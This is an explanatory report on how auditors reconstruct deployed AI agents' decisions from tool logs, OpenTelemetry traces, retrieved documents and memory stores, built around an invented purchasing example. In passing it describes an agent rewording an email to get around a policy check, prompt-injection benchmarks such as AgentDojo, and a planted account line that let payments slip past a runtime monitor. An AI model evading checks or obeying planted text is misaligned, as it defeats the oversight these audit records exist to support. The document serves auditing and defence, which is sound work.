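# Reconstructing the decisions of deployed AI agents from logs, retrieved documents and memory

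## What is an agent's decision made from, and what does reconstructing it mean?

An AI agent is a language model that software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model reads text, outputs a request for an action such as a web search or a purchase, and reads the result before requesting the next action. When an agent does something unexpected, someone may have to work out from the surviving records how the decision came about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a separate principle, auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions both during the run and after it.

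Many agents act on information kept from earlier sessions as well as on the user's request, so reconstructing a decision can require more evidence than the request itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems whose behaviour depends on state accumulated before the current prompt. In one of its examples, a stored preference silently sets the default arguments of a tool call. The user sees the request and the outcome but may not know that the preference exists.

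### Forty chairs

In this invented example, a company's purchasing agent receives a request to buy 40 office chairs. Supplier A offers them for €3,960 and supplier B for €4,180, and the agent orders from B. Before the order, the model had read a preference that the agent stored in an earlier session and a page of the company's purchasing policy that the agent retrieved in this one. Both favoured B. Some months later, an auditor asks why the agent passed over the cheaper offer. By then the harness has rewritten the preference and the purchasing department has rewritten the page, so the current versions do not show the auditor what the model read.

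### One step of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a text called the model input and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the call and its result to the text, and sends the longer text back. The loop stops when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

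The chair order takes four steps. At step 1 the model outputs a call for quotes, and the harness returns the two prices. At step 2 it searches the company's policy pages and gets the page that favours B. At step 3 it outputs the call that places the order. At step 4 it outputs a message to the user saying that the chairs are on their way. The auditor is asking about step 3.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives a compact notation for this:

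a_k ~ π(· | s_k)

Here s_k is the model input at step k, the exact state from which the agent decides, and a_k is the action. The policy, π, is the language model together with the way the provider samples its output. The tilde means that a_k is drawn at random according to the probabilities that π assigns to all possible actions, given s_k. The tool then returns a result, o_k, and the next step begins.

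The formula implies that a preference stored in the agent's memory on the day of the order had no effect on the order if the harness never put it into any model input. If the harness put the preference into the input at step 1 and removed it before step 3, it can have affected step 3 only through what the earlier steps left in the history. The formula also implies that s_3 determines only the probabilities of the possible actions, so the same input might have produced an order with supplier A on another draw.

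### What goes into the model input

Shah's s_k consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. For an audit, it helps to distinguish six parts: system prompt, tool descriptions, session history, retrieved documents, retrieved memories and settings. These come from different places, and different people change them at different times.

The system prompt contains the product maker's standing instructions, which can change a lot from one model to the next. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80 per cent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its own coding evaluations. Anyone who examines an older run therefore needs the prompt in use at the time. In transcripts of its own staff's use, Anthropic also found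 single requests in which the system prompt, other instruction files and the user's message contradicted each other about how much documentation to write. In such cases, even a complete record of the input may not show which instruction the model followed.

Tool descriptions give the name, purpose and arguments of each function the model may call. In Codex, these descriptions come from the harness, OpenAI's servers and servers the user has connected. A connected server can change its list of tools during a session.

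The session history contains the user's messages, the model's earlier actions and the tool results. When it grows too long for the model, the harness replaces older parts with a shorter version, which engineers call compaction. Bolin reports that Codex now gets part of this shorter version from OpenAI's server as an encrypted item. The harness keeps this item in the context for later steps, but its operator cannot read it.

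Retrieved documents are the pages, files and search results that a tool fetched. They enter the history as tool results, but the originals stay at their source, where their owners can edit them.

Retrieved memories come from the memory store, the collection of entries that the agent keeps between sessions. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes two ways an entry can reach the model. The harness inserts it on its own schedule, or the model requests it through a memory tool. The model may receive the whole entry, a search preview, or only the beginning if a length limit cut the entry off. The store also changes, partly through consolidation, in which software (often a model) merges or rewrites entries. The user may not have written any of the entries. Claude Code, for example, used to rely on users to save memories with a keyboard shortcut but now saves them automatically.

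Some settings reach the model as text. Codex, for example, gives the model text stating which folders it may write to and when it must ask for permission, and a purchasing agent might receive its spending limit the same way. Other settings, such as the name of the model and the sampling temperature (a number that controls how random the draw is), are sent alongside the text. Strictly speaking, these belong to π and not to s_k, but an investigator who lacks them cannot tell which π made the decision.

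Codex normally builds each input by adding to the end of the previous one, so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. As long as it does, s_4 contains all of s_3, and one saved text would cover the entire run. This no longer holds after compaction, or when a harness inserts memory text into an outgoing request without saving it in the session history, a case that Xu and colleagues had to design for. The request that leaves the user's machine also differs slightly from the text that the model processes, because OpenAI's server supplies the system message and decides the order of the first few items.

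### The records that may survive

The simplest record is a tool log, which lists the agent's tool calls, sometimes with their arguments and results. In the chair example, it would contain the order to supplier B and, if the operator kept results, the two quotes.

A trace links the steps of one run in time order, usually as units called spans. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines one type of span that represents a single call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call. How finely to divide a run is a matter of judgement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that the unit be the smallest event in which one actor receives a defined input and produces something that another component uses. According to the paper, recording every token yields thousands of events without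 making any decision visible.

A request capture is a stored copy of the exact input and output of each model call. Xu and colleagues obtain one by placing a recorder between the harness and the model's API. The recorder also captures memory text that the harness inserts but does not save. How much a captured request contains depends on the harness. Codex repeats the whole conversation in every request, so each one can be understood without the others. OpenAI's API also lets a program refer to an earlier response by its identifier, and a copy of such a request made on the user's side would lack the history it refers to.

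The remaining two records concern the memory store. A memory snapshot is a copy of the whole store as it stood at one moment. An event journal is an append-only list of every change to the store. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built a system that keeps both, and they define the one through the other:

S(v_j) = snap(e_1, …, e_t)

The snapshot S of version v_j is the state after all the changes up to the t-th, the last one before that version. Anyone with the complete journal can therefore rebuild any past state, but this is slow when the journal is long, so Su and colleagues also store the snapshots. Someone with only occasional snapshots knows the store's state at those times but has to guess at the changes in between.

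The idea is much older than language models. *Event Sourcing* (2005), an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, explains it with ships. A simple tracking program stores where each ship is now. A program that stores every arrival and departure can also work out where each ship was on any past date. This works only if the program records every change. It must also keep the outside information it used. To repeat a calculation from 5 December, for example, it needs that day's exchange rate. An agent's memory often has neither a complete record of changes nor a copy of the outside information. Su and colleagues observe that once the software has overwritten or merged an entry, the earlier state is often no longer available in a form that can be audited. The auditor has this problem with the preference for supplier B.

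Even a perfect journal of the store would not contain the policy page or show which memories the harness selected for step 3. *RegenHarness* (2026), which describes a harness for robots, makes a similar distinction. Its ordered event records are enough to reconstruct how far a task had got, but repeating a decision of the model exactly also requires the original contents of the context, the set of candidates, the configuration, the model's outputs and any randomness.

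### Three goals of reconstruction

The auditor may be asking what the agent did, what the model received, or why the agent acted as it did.

To establish what the agent did, the auditor needs the tool calls with their arguments and results, and preferably confirmation from an outside source. Here, the tool log shows that the agent requested an order for €4,180 and that the tool reported success, and Supplier B's invoice confirms that the order existed.

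It is harder to establish what the model received at step 3. This requires either a capture of the request or the version of each input part used that day, together with the rules the harness used to combine them. A link to the policy page is not enough because it leads to the new page. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly says that a pointer to the current state of a repository is insufficient because the state will change before anyone reviews it. *Memorix* (2026) identifies a run snapshot as the record of what one agent saw. The snapshot freezes a single execution so that it can be resumed or played back.

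*Agent libOS* (2026) describes something in between, software that keeps a manifest for each model call. The manifest lists the candidate objects for the input, whether the harness included or omitted each one, and why, for example a missing permission or lack of space. The omissions can matter as much as the rest. If the harness had dropped supplier A's quote for lack of space, the order to B would look quite different. But the manifest stores a hash of each text, a short fingerprint computed from it, instead of the text itself. An auditor who finds an old copy of the policy page could check it against the hash, but without a copy would learn only that there was a page.

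Engineers use the term "decision provenance" for the record of which inputs an action drew on and where those inputs came from. Software can record where an input came from when the input arrives. But the claim that an action drew on that input is causal, so it is part of explaining why the agent acted.

In Shah's notation, to ask whether the stored preference m led to the order is to compare two probabilities:

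π(order from B | s_3) and π(order from B | s_3 without m)

The run itself provides one sample from the first distribution and none from the second, so evidence about the difference between them has to come from elsewhere. It typically comes from replay, which means running the recorded decision again with some or all of its inputs taken from the record. Attribution is the general term for estimating how much a given input or step contributed to an action.

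Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, sort the links in an agent's record by their origin. The harness emits some links during the run, a person or a model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest itself, as when it cites a source. They consider the declared links the weakest. In their scheme, the link from an input to the decision it shaped is always an inference, because a log can show that a message arrived but not that the outcome would have been different without it. This fits poorly with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which advises developers to log the influence of retrieved information on decisions, along with tool calls and parameters. A harness can log the retrieved information, but it can log the influence only as the model's own account or as somebody's estimate.

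There is evidence that agents often do not use the text they receive. Xu and colleagues had a model judge 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents with memory. It judged most of the entries the memory systems delivered to be irrelevant to the task. Of the relevant entries, it found that the agents left between 51 and 80 per cent unused, depending on the system. These findings rest on the model's reading of the records, and the runs were not repeated with each entry removed. Still, they make it hard to argue that the preference must have mattered because it was in the input.

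"Why" can also be a question about justification. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false memory can cause an action without giving any support for it. The policy page may have justified buying from B while the stored preference caused the order. An auditor checking compliance might be satisfied with the page, but an engineer trying to prevent the next such order would need to know about the preference. Because both texts favoured B, a complete copy of s_3 is not enough to tell whether either text alone would have produced the order, whether both were needed, or whether neither affected it and the agent chose B for another reason, such as the earlier delivery promised in supplier B's quote.

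## What do the logs of deployed agents record?

The auditor of the chair order needs the model input at step 3, but ordinary logging software often records only when a model call happened, which model responded, and how much text went in and out. What else the log contains depends on which part of the system wrote it and which options the operator turned on.

### Application logs and tool logs

An application log contains the messages programmers chose to write, usually to help them find faults. For the chair order, it might hold one line with the time, the address of the ordering service and a success code. The auditor would learn that the company's software sent an order, but perhaps not that an agent requested it.

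A tool log records the agent's own calls, but its usefulness depends on which fields it includes. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In the chairs example, a similar entry would show that the agent called the order function but omit the supplier and the price.

Logs can also omit the attempts that led up to an action. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the completed steps, the auditor sees a query of customer records followed by an email and cannot tell a normal run from one in which the agent got around the check. In the chair case, if the agent first tried to order from supplier A and the ordering software rejected the attempt, that rejection may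 explain the choice of B, and examining the stored preference would not reveal it. According to Nian and colleagues, current traces rarely mark retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate phases.

A harness can keep a fuller tool log by recording calls at a point that every call must pass through. Aegis, a program built by some of the same researchers, sits between the model's tool call and the function that carries it out. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time, and whether it allowed the call, blocked it or held it for a person to review. With Aegis, the auditor would have the supplier, the price and the decision on the order.

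The preference for B might still be missing. A tool log can contain it only if the model requested it through a memory tool, because the harness can insert it without a tool call. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and found an add-on that told the agent to edit MEMORY.md, a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. A log of file operations could show that edit, but it would not show what the agent was going to read next time unless it also kept the contents.

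### Traces under the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardise the names of fields in a trace. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, summarises the common fields for a model call as the provider, the type of operation, the model requested, the model that responded, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models process). The span's start and end times give the call's duration. Recording both model names helps auditors because a provider may resolve a general model name to a particular version.

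OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme from single model calls to agents. One span type describes the creation of an agent, and an example from the database company Greptime (2026) includes the agent's name. When several agents were running, these spans let an investigator see which one a model call belonged to.

OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, describes capturing the text of prompts and responses as opt-in under the conventions. Greptime notes that operators must also explicitly enable content capture in the package that adds OpenTelemetry to OpenAI's programming library. This default is sensible because prompts often contain customers' and companies' data. A default trace of step 3 would therefore give the auditor a time, a model name and a token count, but neither the preference nor the policy page. An unusually high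 token count might suggest that the harness had added something to the input, but it would not show what was added.

According to TrueFoundry, the current OpenTelemetry conventions define retrieval and memory operations, but an auditor cannot assume that a given trace contains them. The conventions specify names for these operations, but the harness still has to record them. The conventions also have the status "Development", and under OpenTelemetry's transition rule, existing packages by default keep emitting the version they already used (1.36.0 or earlier). Operators get the newest version only if they set an option and the package supports it. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say that they follow the OpenTelemetry conventions, yet have different fields in their traces.

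Even a span for a memory operation may leave out the entry's history. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) compared OpenTelemetry spans with a more detailed record of their own design. The spans supplied timestamps, component roles and tool call identifiers. They lacked labels for how far to trust each source, the user's constraints that compaction had dropped, the entries that consolidation had used to make a new memory, and the number of times the agent had used an approval. In the authors' own test with deliberately inserted faults, the spans led to the faulty step in 10.8 per cent of the faulty runs.

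Shah and Kathrotia propose instead that the harness write a record whenever it moves information. When the harness assembles a model input, it records hashes of the instruction files, tool descriptions and recalled memories, along with its decisions about which memories to admit. When it saves a memory, it records who wrote it and which passages it came from. When it merges memories, it records which entries it combined and which ones the result replaced. The full text goes into a separate store with restricted access, and the record contains a pointer to it. In the chairs example, the auditor could use such records to trace the order back to the preference, and then to the session in which the agent saved it. So far this is a research prototype, which Shah and Kathrotia tested on staged runs but not on a live commercial system.

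### Logs from model and cloud providers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and AWS offer business customers audit or compliance logs. What these logs can contain depends on which parts of the agent the provider runs. A provider that supplies only the model can store each model input, including the sentence about supplier B. But it receives that sentence as part of a longer text and cannot see the purchasing company's memory store, where the harness saved the preference and later rewrote it. A cloud company that also hosts the harness and the store could log those changes too.

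Logs of this kind may record what administrators do as well as what agents do. An entry showing who raised the agent's spending limit, and when, can establish what the settings were on the day of the order, but it does not help with the preference or the policy page. A log may also show that a user or program called a model without containing the text of the call. For each product, the customer has to check separately whether it stores text, whether text capture is on by default, and whether it records changes to memory.

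### The Agent Audit Trail draft

People have tried to define one log format for all agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is one such proposal. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, and the "Standards Track" status in its header is only what Sharif intends. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

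Each entry in the format has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent and its software version, the session, the type, details and outcome of the action, and a hash of the previous entry that makes later changes detectable. The seven types of action are tool call, tool response, decision, delegation to another agent, escalation to a person or a higher authority, error, and lifecycle event, such as the start of a session.

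To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw model input and output in the format's audit entries and provides optional fields for their hashes. The arguments of a tool call also appear only as a hash. An operator who wants the text must keep it in a separate system and link it to the entry's identifier. Without that text, the auditor could only check guesses against the hash, as with the hashed manifests of *Agent libOS*. A guess would have to match the order exactly as the tool received it, so it would fail if the arguments included one unknown value, such as a random order number.

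In a worked example from Sharif's first version, from March 2026, a payment agent screens a transfer of £500 against a sanctions list, approves it and sends it. The log entry for the decision gives a confidence of 0.97, the number of alternatives considered (two), a reference to version 3.2 of the payment policy, and a hash of the agent's reasoning. It does not describe the alternatives. The amount appears only because the entry has a field for estimated cost, and the payee's name does not appear. The policy's version number is the most useful item for an auditor, who could ask the company for that version. A similar reference in the chair log would have solved the problem of the rewritten policy page, if the purchasing department had kept the old text.

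The log has no action type or field for memory. A harness could log a call to a memory tool as an ordinary tool call, but a preference that the harness inserted automatically would affect only the logged hash of the input. Two runs with different preferences would have different hashes, and the log would not record the reason.

The August version adds a field for whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, an entry recording the authorisation decision must come before any action that moves money. This would give the auditor evidence that some check preceded the order, though the check might have been automatic.

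| Record | Main fields | Text of prompts and responses | Memory reads and writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application log | Messages chosen by the programmers | Only if the programmers included it | Only if the programmers included them |
| Basic tool log | Tool calls, sometimes with arguments and results | No, apart from text in arguments or results | Only those made through a tool |
| OpenTelemetry model-call spans | Operation, provider, models, token counts, timing | On request | Operations defined in the current conventions; origins of merged entries missing |
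| Aegis | Tool name, arguments, output, time, decision to allow or block | No, apart from text in arguments or outputs | Only those made through a tool |
| Sharif's draft format | Agent, session, time, action, outcome, hashes | Forbidden in the log; optional hashes | No dedicated field or action type |
| Shah and Kathrotia's prototype | Sources, labels, checks and approvals for each movement of information | In a separate store, with pointers from the log | Yes, including merges |

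### Covered and recoverable actions

A log can mention every action and still be nearly useless. Nian and colleagues express this with two metrics. The Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions about which the log contains anything at all. Record Fidelity (RF) is the average share of needed fields that survive for the actions the log does contain. Let R be the set of relevant actions and C the subset that the log covers. For an action x, let N(x) be the fields needed to reconstruct its effect on the outside world, and K(x) the fields that the log kept. Then:

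ACR = |C| / |R|

RF = (1/|C|) · Σ |N(x) ∩ K(x)| / |N(x)|, with the sum over all x in C

The chair order has three tool calls: the request for quotes, the search of the policy pages and the order. Suppose reconstructing each call requires three fields (the tool's name, the arguments and the result). A log with only the names has an ACR of 3/3 = 1 and an RF of 1/3. It covers all three actions, but the auditor cannot recover any of them. A log that keeps the order in full and drops the other two calls has an ACR of 1/3 and an RF of 1. The auditor could prove what the agent bought but would not have the quotes or the policy page.

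Both metrics give every action the same weight. If an agent made 300 harmless searches and one purchase, and the log omitted only the purchase, the ACR would still be above 0.99. The result also depends on which actions the operator counts as relevant. Nian and colleagues list tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. This list covers a change to memory if the memory is a file or database that the agent edits, but otherwise an operator might not think to count it. Because N(x) concerns the effect of an action, a log could score 1 on both metrics without recording any of the model's inputs.

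Nian and colleagues also write that, for most deployed agent systems, people cannot say with confidence what happened, whether it complied with policy or who was responsible. They may well be right, but they did not measure this. Their evidence comes from open-source projects and tools they built themselves. They did not examine commercial deployments, some of which may have internal logs that outsiders never see.

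### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the purchasing company requires a manager's approval before any order above €4,000, and the order from supplier B cost €4,180. The auditor's log contains the supplier, amount, time and result of the order, but it has no field for approvals. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the log whether the manager approved the order or nobody asked her.

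For such cases Nian and colleagues add a third verdict to "comply" and "violate", which they write as ⊥ and call undecidable. They then prove a short proposition. Let r be a rule that a machine can check, F_r the set of fields needed to decide it, and E_r the steps whose records could supply those fields. If some field f in F_r is missing from the log L for every step in E_r, then

r(L) = ⊥

The proof follows from their definition, under which a rule is decidable only if each field in F_r appears somewhere in the relevant steps of the log. If f is missing from all of them, the rule is not decidable. For the chairs, F_r contains the amount, the approval and the order in which they occurred, and the approval is missing from every step. Logging more orders in the same format would not let the company check the approval rule on any order to which it applies.

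An empty approval field would be far more useful than no field, because if the harness reliably logged every approval, the lack of one before the order to B would be evidence of a violation. Without the field, the lack of a logged approval is not evidence of what the manager did.

Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, and the definition behind it is a little too strict. If the agent had ordered from supplier A for €3,960, the amount alone would show that the rule did not apply. The proposition would still return ⊥, because it fixes the set of needed fields for the rule as a whole and not for each case. A sensible checker would look at the amount first. Evidence from elsewhere, such as an email from the manager, might also settle a question that cannot be settled from the log. The proposition covers only what follows from the log, and only rules that a machine can check, so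 it does not cover whether supplier B offered better value, even when the log contains every field.

### Replaying recorded runs through a monitor

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran into the missing approvals when they tested, in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, whether a program could detect harmful behaviour by checking an agent's recorded actions against formal rules. They used existing recordings from three safety benchmarks instead of running agents. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails and other content can steer an agent. STAC consists of chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but cause harm together. R-Judge contains agent records that its makers labelled safe or unsafe.

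The rules are in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events and the time between them. One of them reads:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

At every point in the run (□), for every a, if the agent takes a destructive action on a, an approval for a must have occurred at some earlier point (♦). Four similar rules cover payments, switching off protections, sending information out, and changing devices or settings. Kekatos and colleagues converted each run into a list of typed events and checked the lists against the rules, using MonPoly, an existing program, for the STAC chains. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool that confirms the deletion, and deletes the entry. The conversion drops the first two calls, which only read data, and records the other two as an approval followed by a destructive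 action, so the monitor raises no alarm.

Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs examined, in 6 of 483 STAC chains and in 2 of 571 R-Judge records. When the monitor found no approval, it treated the action as unapproved. On AgentDojo it therefore flagged every run that contained a risky type of action. It caught 70.1 per cent of successful attacks but also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 per cent. With so few harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly lie between 22 and 38 per cent. In the banking tasks, where legitimate users also want to send money, the monitor flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

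Kekatos and colleagues point out that a simple keyword list would have produced the same verdicts on AgentDojo. Under the three-valued scheme of Nian and colleagues, the monitor should have returned ⊥ instead of raising those alarms, because the recordings contained no information about approvals. It would then have raised no false alarms, but it would also have caught no attacks.

These recordings come from benchmarks designed to measure whether attacks succeed, so the figures are not an estimate of what companies' logs contain. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and no further input, so there would be no approvals to record even if the logs had a field for them.

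Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5 per cent of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, and the permissions appear only in the text of the user's messages. A log of tool calls alone would omit all of them, and so would a trace with text capture turned off. Because tracing software turns text capture off by default for privacy, it can be impossible to tell from a trace whether an agent followed an approval rule, even when the user did approve.

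None of the three safety benchmarks recorded clock times either. The recordings preserve the order of calls, so they can show that an approval came before an action but not how long before. To show why elapsed time matters, Kekatos and colleagues wrote artificial logs for a rule under which consent is valid for 24 hours. The monitor accepts a data export 12 hours after consent and flags the same export after 48 hours. If the purchasing company's approvals lapsed after a day, the auditor would need the times of both the approval and the order.

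The recordings were more useful when they included details about the recipient. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a payment only if the payee's account has not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70 per cent. There were only 25 harmless runs in that comparison, but the narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs with many different models.

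It also created a new weakness. When the researchers planted one line of text formatted as an account entry, the rule passed 94 per cent of the payments it had previously flagged, treating them as payments to known accounts. They fixed this by accepting an account only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then had no effect, and detection stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get through. An investigator can therefore trust a "source" field only if the harness filled it in from its own record of the call. If the harness copied the field from the retrieved text, whoever wrote that text could have forged the source.

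Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event in future recordings: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source, an approval identifier, a session identifier, the state before, the state after, and the trust domain (a label for how far to trust the data's origin). The harness has all of this information when it calls a tool, and it would be enough to check the manager's approval of the chair order. The list has no field for the model input or the memories in it, so the auditor would still have to look elsewhere to find out why the agent preferred supplier B.

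## What trace do retrieved documents and accumulated preferences leave?

The harness had selected the policy page and the preference for supplier B from larger collections. To find out what the model read, the auditor has to reconstruct that selection and the later changes to both texts.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an agent's memory with two formulas:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

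M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

In session t, the user makes the request x_t. The retrieval method ρ searches M_{t−1}, the memory store left by the previous session, and returns the text c_t, which the harness adds to the request. After the session, the memory software U takes the full record of the session, τ_t, and produces the new store, M_t. The first formula also describes a search of the policy pages if M stands for the pages and x for the search query.

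To recompute c_t, the auditor needs the store, the request and the retrieval method as they were at the time. If nobody kept the store, the auditor can try to rebuild it with the second formula, starting with an empty store and applying U to each saved session in order. This works only if U always gives the same result for the same input, which it may not, because U usually includes calls to a language model.

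### From the query to the model input

At step 2 of the order, the agent searched the policy pages. Such a search typically has five stages.

Retrieval starts with a query. The user asked for 40 office chairs, but the model wrote the search text, perhaps "preferred supplier office furniture". The harness may add filters, for example to exclude pages the user isn't allowed to read. A different query, or the same query under another employee's account, could have returned a different page. The record therefore needs the exact query, the filters and the account. A full tool log contains the query if the model requested the search, but not if the harness looked up memories on its own.

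The search software then looks in an index instead of reading the pages. To build the index, it splits each page into passages and computes either word statistics or an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A common measure of how well a passage d fits a query q is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

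The closer the value is to 1, the better the fit. Both lists of numbers come from an embedding model, so a new embedding model changes every score even if nobody has edited a page. The index can also lag behind the pages. If the purchasing department edited the policy on Monday and the software updated the index on Friday, a search on Wednesday used the old passage to find the page. Some systems then give the model the passage stored in the index, and others fetch the current page. The auditor could not tell from the page's edit history alone which text the model received on Wednesday. The record needs to include the index version, the embedding model and the text of the passage.

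Many systems then pass the best candidates to a second model, which compares each one with the query more carefully and ranks them. The harness keeps the first few. If it keeps five and a new ranking model moves the policy page from third place to eighth, the agent no longer receives the page, even though it is still in the index. The record should include the candidates with their scores and order, the version of the ranking model and the number of results the harness kept. Rejected candidates should be included too, because a page that recommended the cheapest supplier may have come sixth.

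The harness then cuts the results to length. Suppose the policy page had an instruction to buy furniture from supplier B, followed by a sentence requiring the cheapest offer on orders under €5,000. If the harness cut the passage after the first sentence, the model received only the instruction to buy from B. The full passage would have favoured A's cheaper offer, because both offers were below €5,000. The record needs to show where the delivered text starts and ends.

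Finally, the harness inserts the text into the model input, usually with a label and alongside other texts. Text labeled "company policy" may influence the model more than text labeled "search result". To cover this stage, the record needs the text as inserted, its label and its position.

Shah and Kathrotia propose recording, for every piece of text an agent reads, its source, its trust and sensitivity labels, a hash of its content, and the tool call that returned it. For agents that work from images of the screen, they add a hash of the screenshot and the regions the software recognised in it. If the operator also keeps the text, an auditor can establish what the model received. To explain why the search returned one page and not another, the auditor would also need the index version and the ranking.

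### Why a document identifier is not enough

Logs often contain only an identifier for a retrieved document, such as a page number or a web address. An auditor can use it to see where the text came from, but after any of the following changes, it may no longer lead to the text the model read.

| Change | What the auditor finds under the identifier | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the page | The new text | The old passage, or a dated version that matches a recorded hash |
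| Software rebuilt the index | The same page, perhaps split into different passages | The text of the passage, or its start and end in a dated copy |
| The company replaced the ranking model | The same page, perhaps at a different rank | The original candidates and their order |
| The harness clipped the text | The whole page | The start and end of the delivered text |
| The source was a live web page | Whatever the site shows now | The text as the agent received it, with the time |

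An internal wiki with a full edit history solves much of the first problem. The auditor can open the version from the day of the order and check it against any recorded hash of the page. A hash of a clipped passage is harder to use because the auditor must first find out where the harness cut the text.

Live web pages are the hardest documents to reconstruct because the company does not control their edit history, and a site may show different content depending on the visitor's country, login or time of visit. If supplier A's price of €3,960 came from its website, a different price on a later visit would not prove that the agent misread the page. Software also converts the page to text before passing it to the model and may drop a table or a footnote, so only a copy of the converted text shows what the model received.

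### How a preference enters the memory store

The policy page at least had an author and was kept where people could read it, whereas a model probably wrote the preference for supplier B.

Suppose that in March an employee tells the agent to use supplier B for the desks in the Lyon office because B has delivered quickly. After the session, the memory software prompts a model to list the facts worth keeping from the conversation. The model outputs "Prefers supplier B for furniture", which already omits the Lyon office and the reason for choosing B.

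The field name a fact is stored under can also vary between sessions. One extraction may use "preferred_supplier" and another "vendor_choice", so a search for the first misses the second. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) calls this schema drift and notes that software can reduce it by making the model fill in a fixed structure. A controlled list of field names also reduces it.

Later passes consolidate the entries. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes TiM, a system that sorts memories into groups by hashing and periodically uses a model to merge redundant entries within each group. In the chair example, the entry about furniture might merge with one about printer paper to become "The company prefers supplier B". The survey warns that such merging can remove exceptions.

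*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in the lessons that agents write down after completing tasks. Even when a model grouped the right experiences together, it could omit the conditions under which a lesson applied, and the general version then interfered with neighbouring tasks. In the same way, a preference about desks in Lyon can influence an order for chairs elsewhere.

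An entry can also expire, either because the software deletes what nobody has used for some time or because a newer statement contradicts it.

### What happens to the old version

Mem0 is a widely used open-source memory library. In its original design, a model decides whether to add, update or delete an entry for each extracted fact. After an update, a search finds only the new text. Mem0's history function returns an entry's earlier texts, so an operator who has kept that history can show the auditor how the entry changed. Mem0 has more than one version of its instructions for writing memories, including a newer "additive" one, so the auditor also needs to know which one the operator was using.

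Graphiti, the open-source software behind the memory service Zep, stores facts as dated relations, such as one between the company and supplier B. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti keeps the old one but gives it an end date. The auditor could therefore look up which facts were valid on the day of the order. Graphiti also stores the original material as "episodes", which help to trace a fact to its origin. However, finding a text in an episode does not prove that the agent later received it. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the episode contained a sentence word for word, but the facts the search returned omitted it.

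Testing the underlying models does not show outsiders how the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude work. *Attention Is Not Retention* points out that the products may use specially trained extractors or further processing, which a test of the bare model would miss. Customers depend on the history the provider chooses to show them.

Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment that supports removing old entries from searches. Once earlier facts had reversed, stores that only added entries did worse than no memory at all, while revoking the contradicted entries kept the agent accurate. But the software can exclude an old entry from searches without erasing it. If it erases the entry, the auditor loses the wording. Overwriting also removes the difference between a preference that changed and one that the user merely withdrew, according to *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). For example, an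 employee who says "we now prefer supplier A" gives a new instruction, while "stop assuming that we want B" only cancels an old one.

Even when an entry links to its source, it may be out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies a stored rule that a newer record has withdrawn, although the rule's source record is intact. Models that could check only a few sources frequently relied on the outdated rule. An auditor could make the same mistake by following the link to a record that supports the preference and not checking for a newer one.

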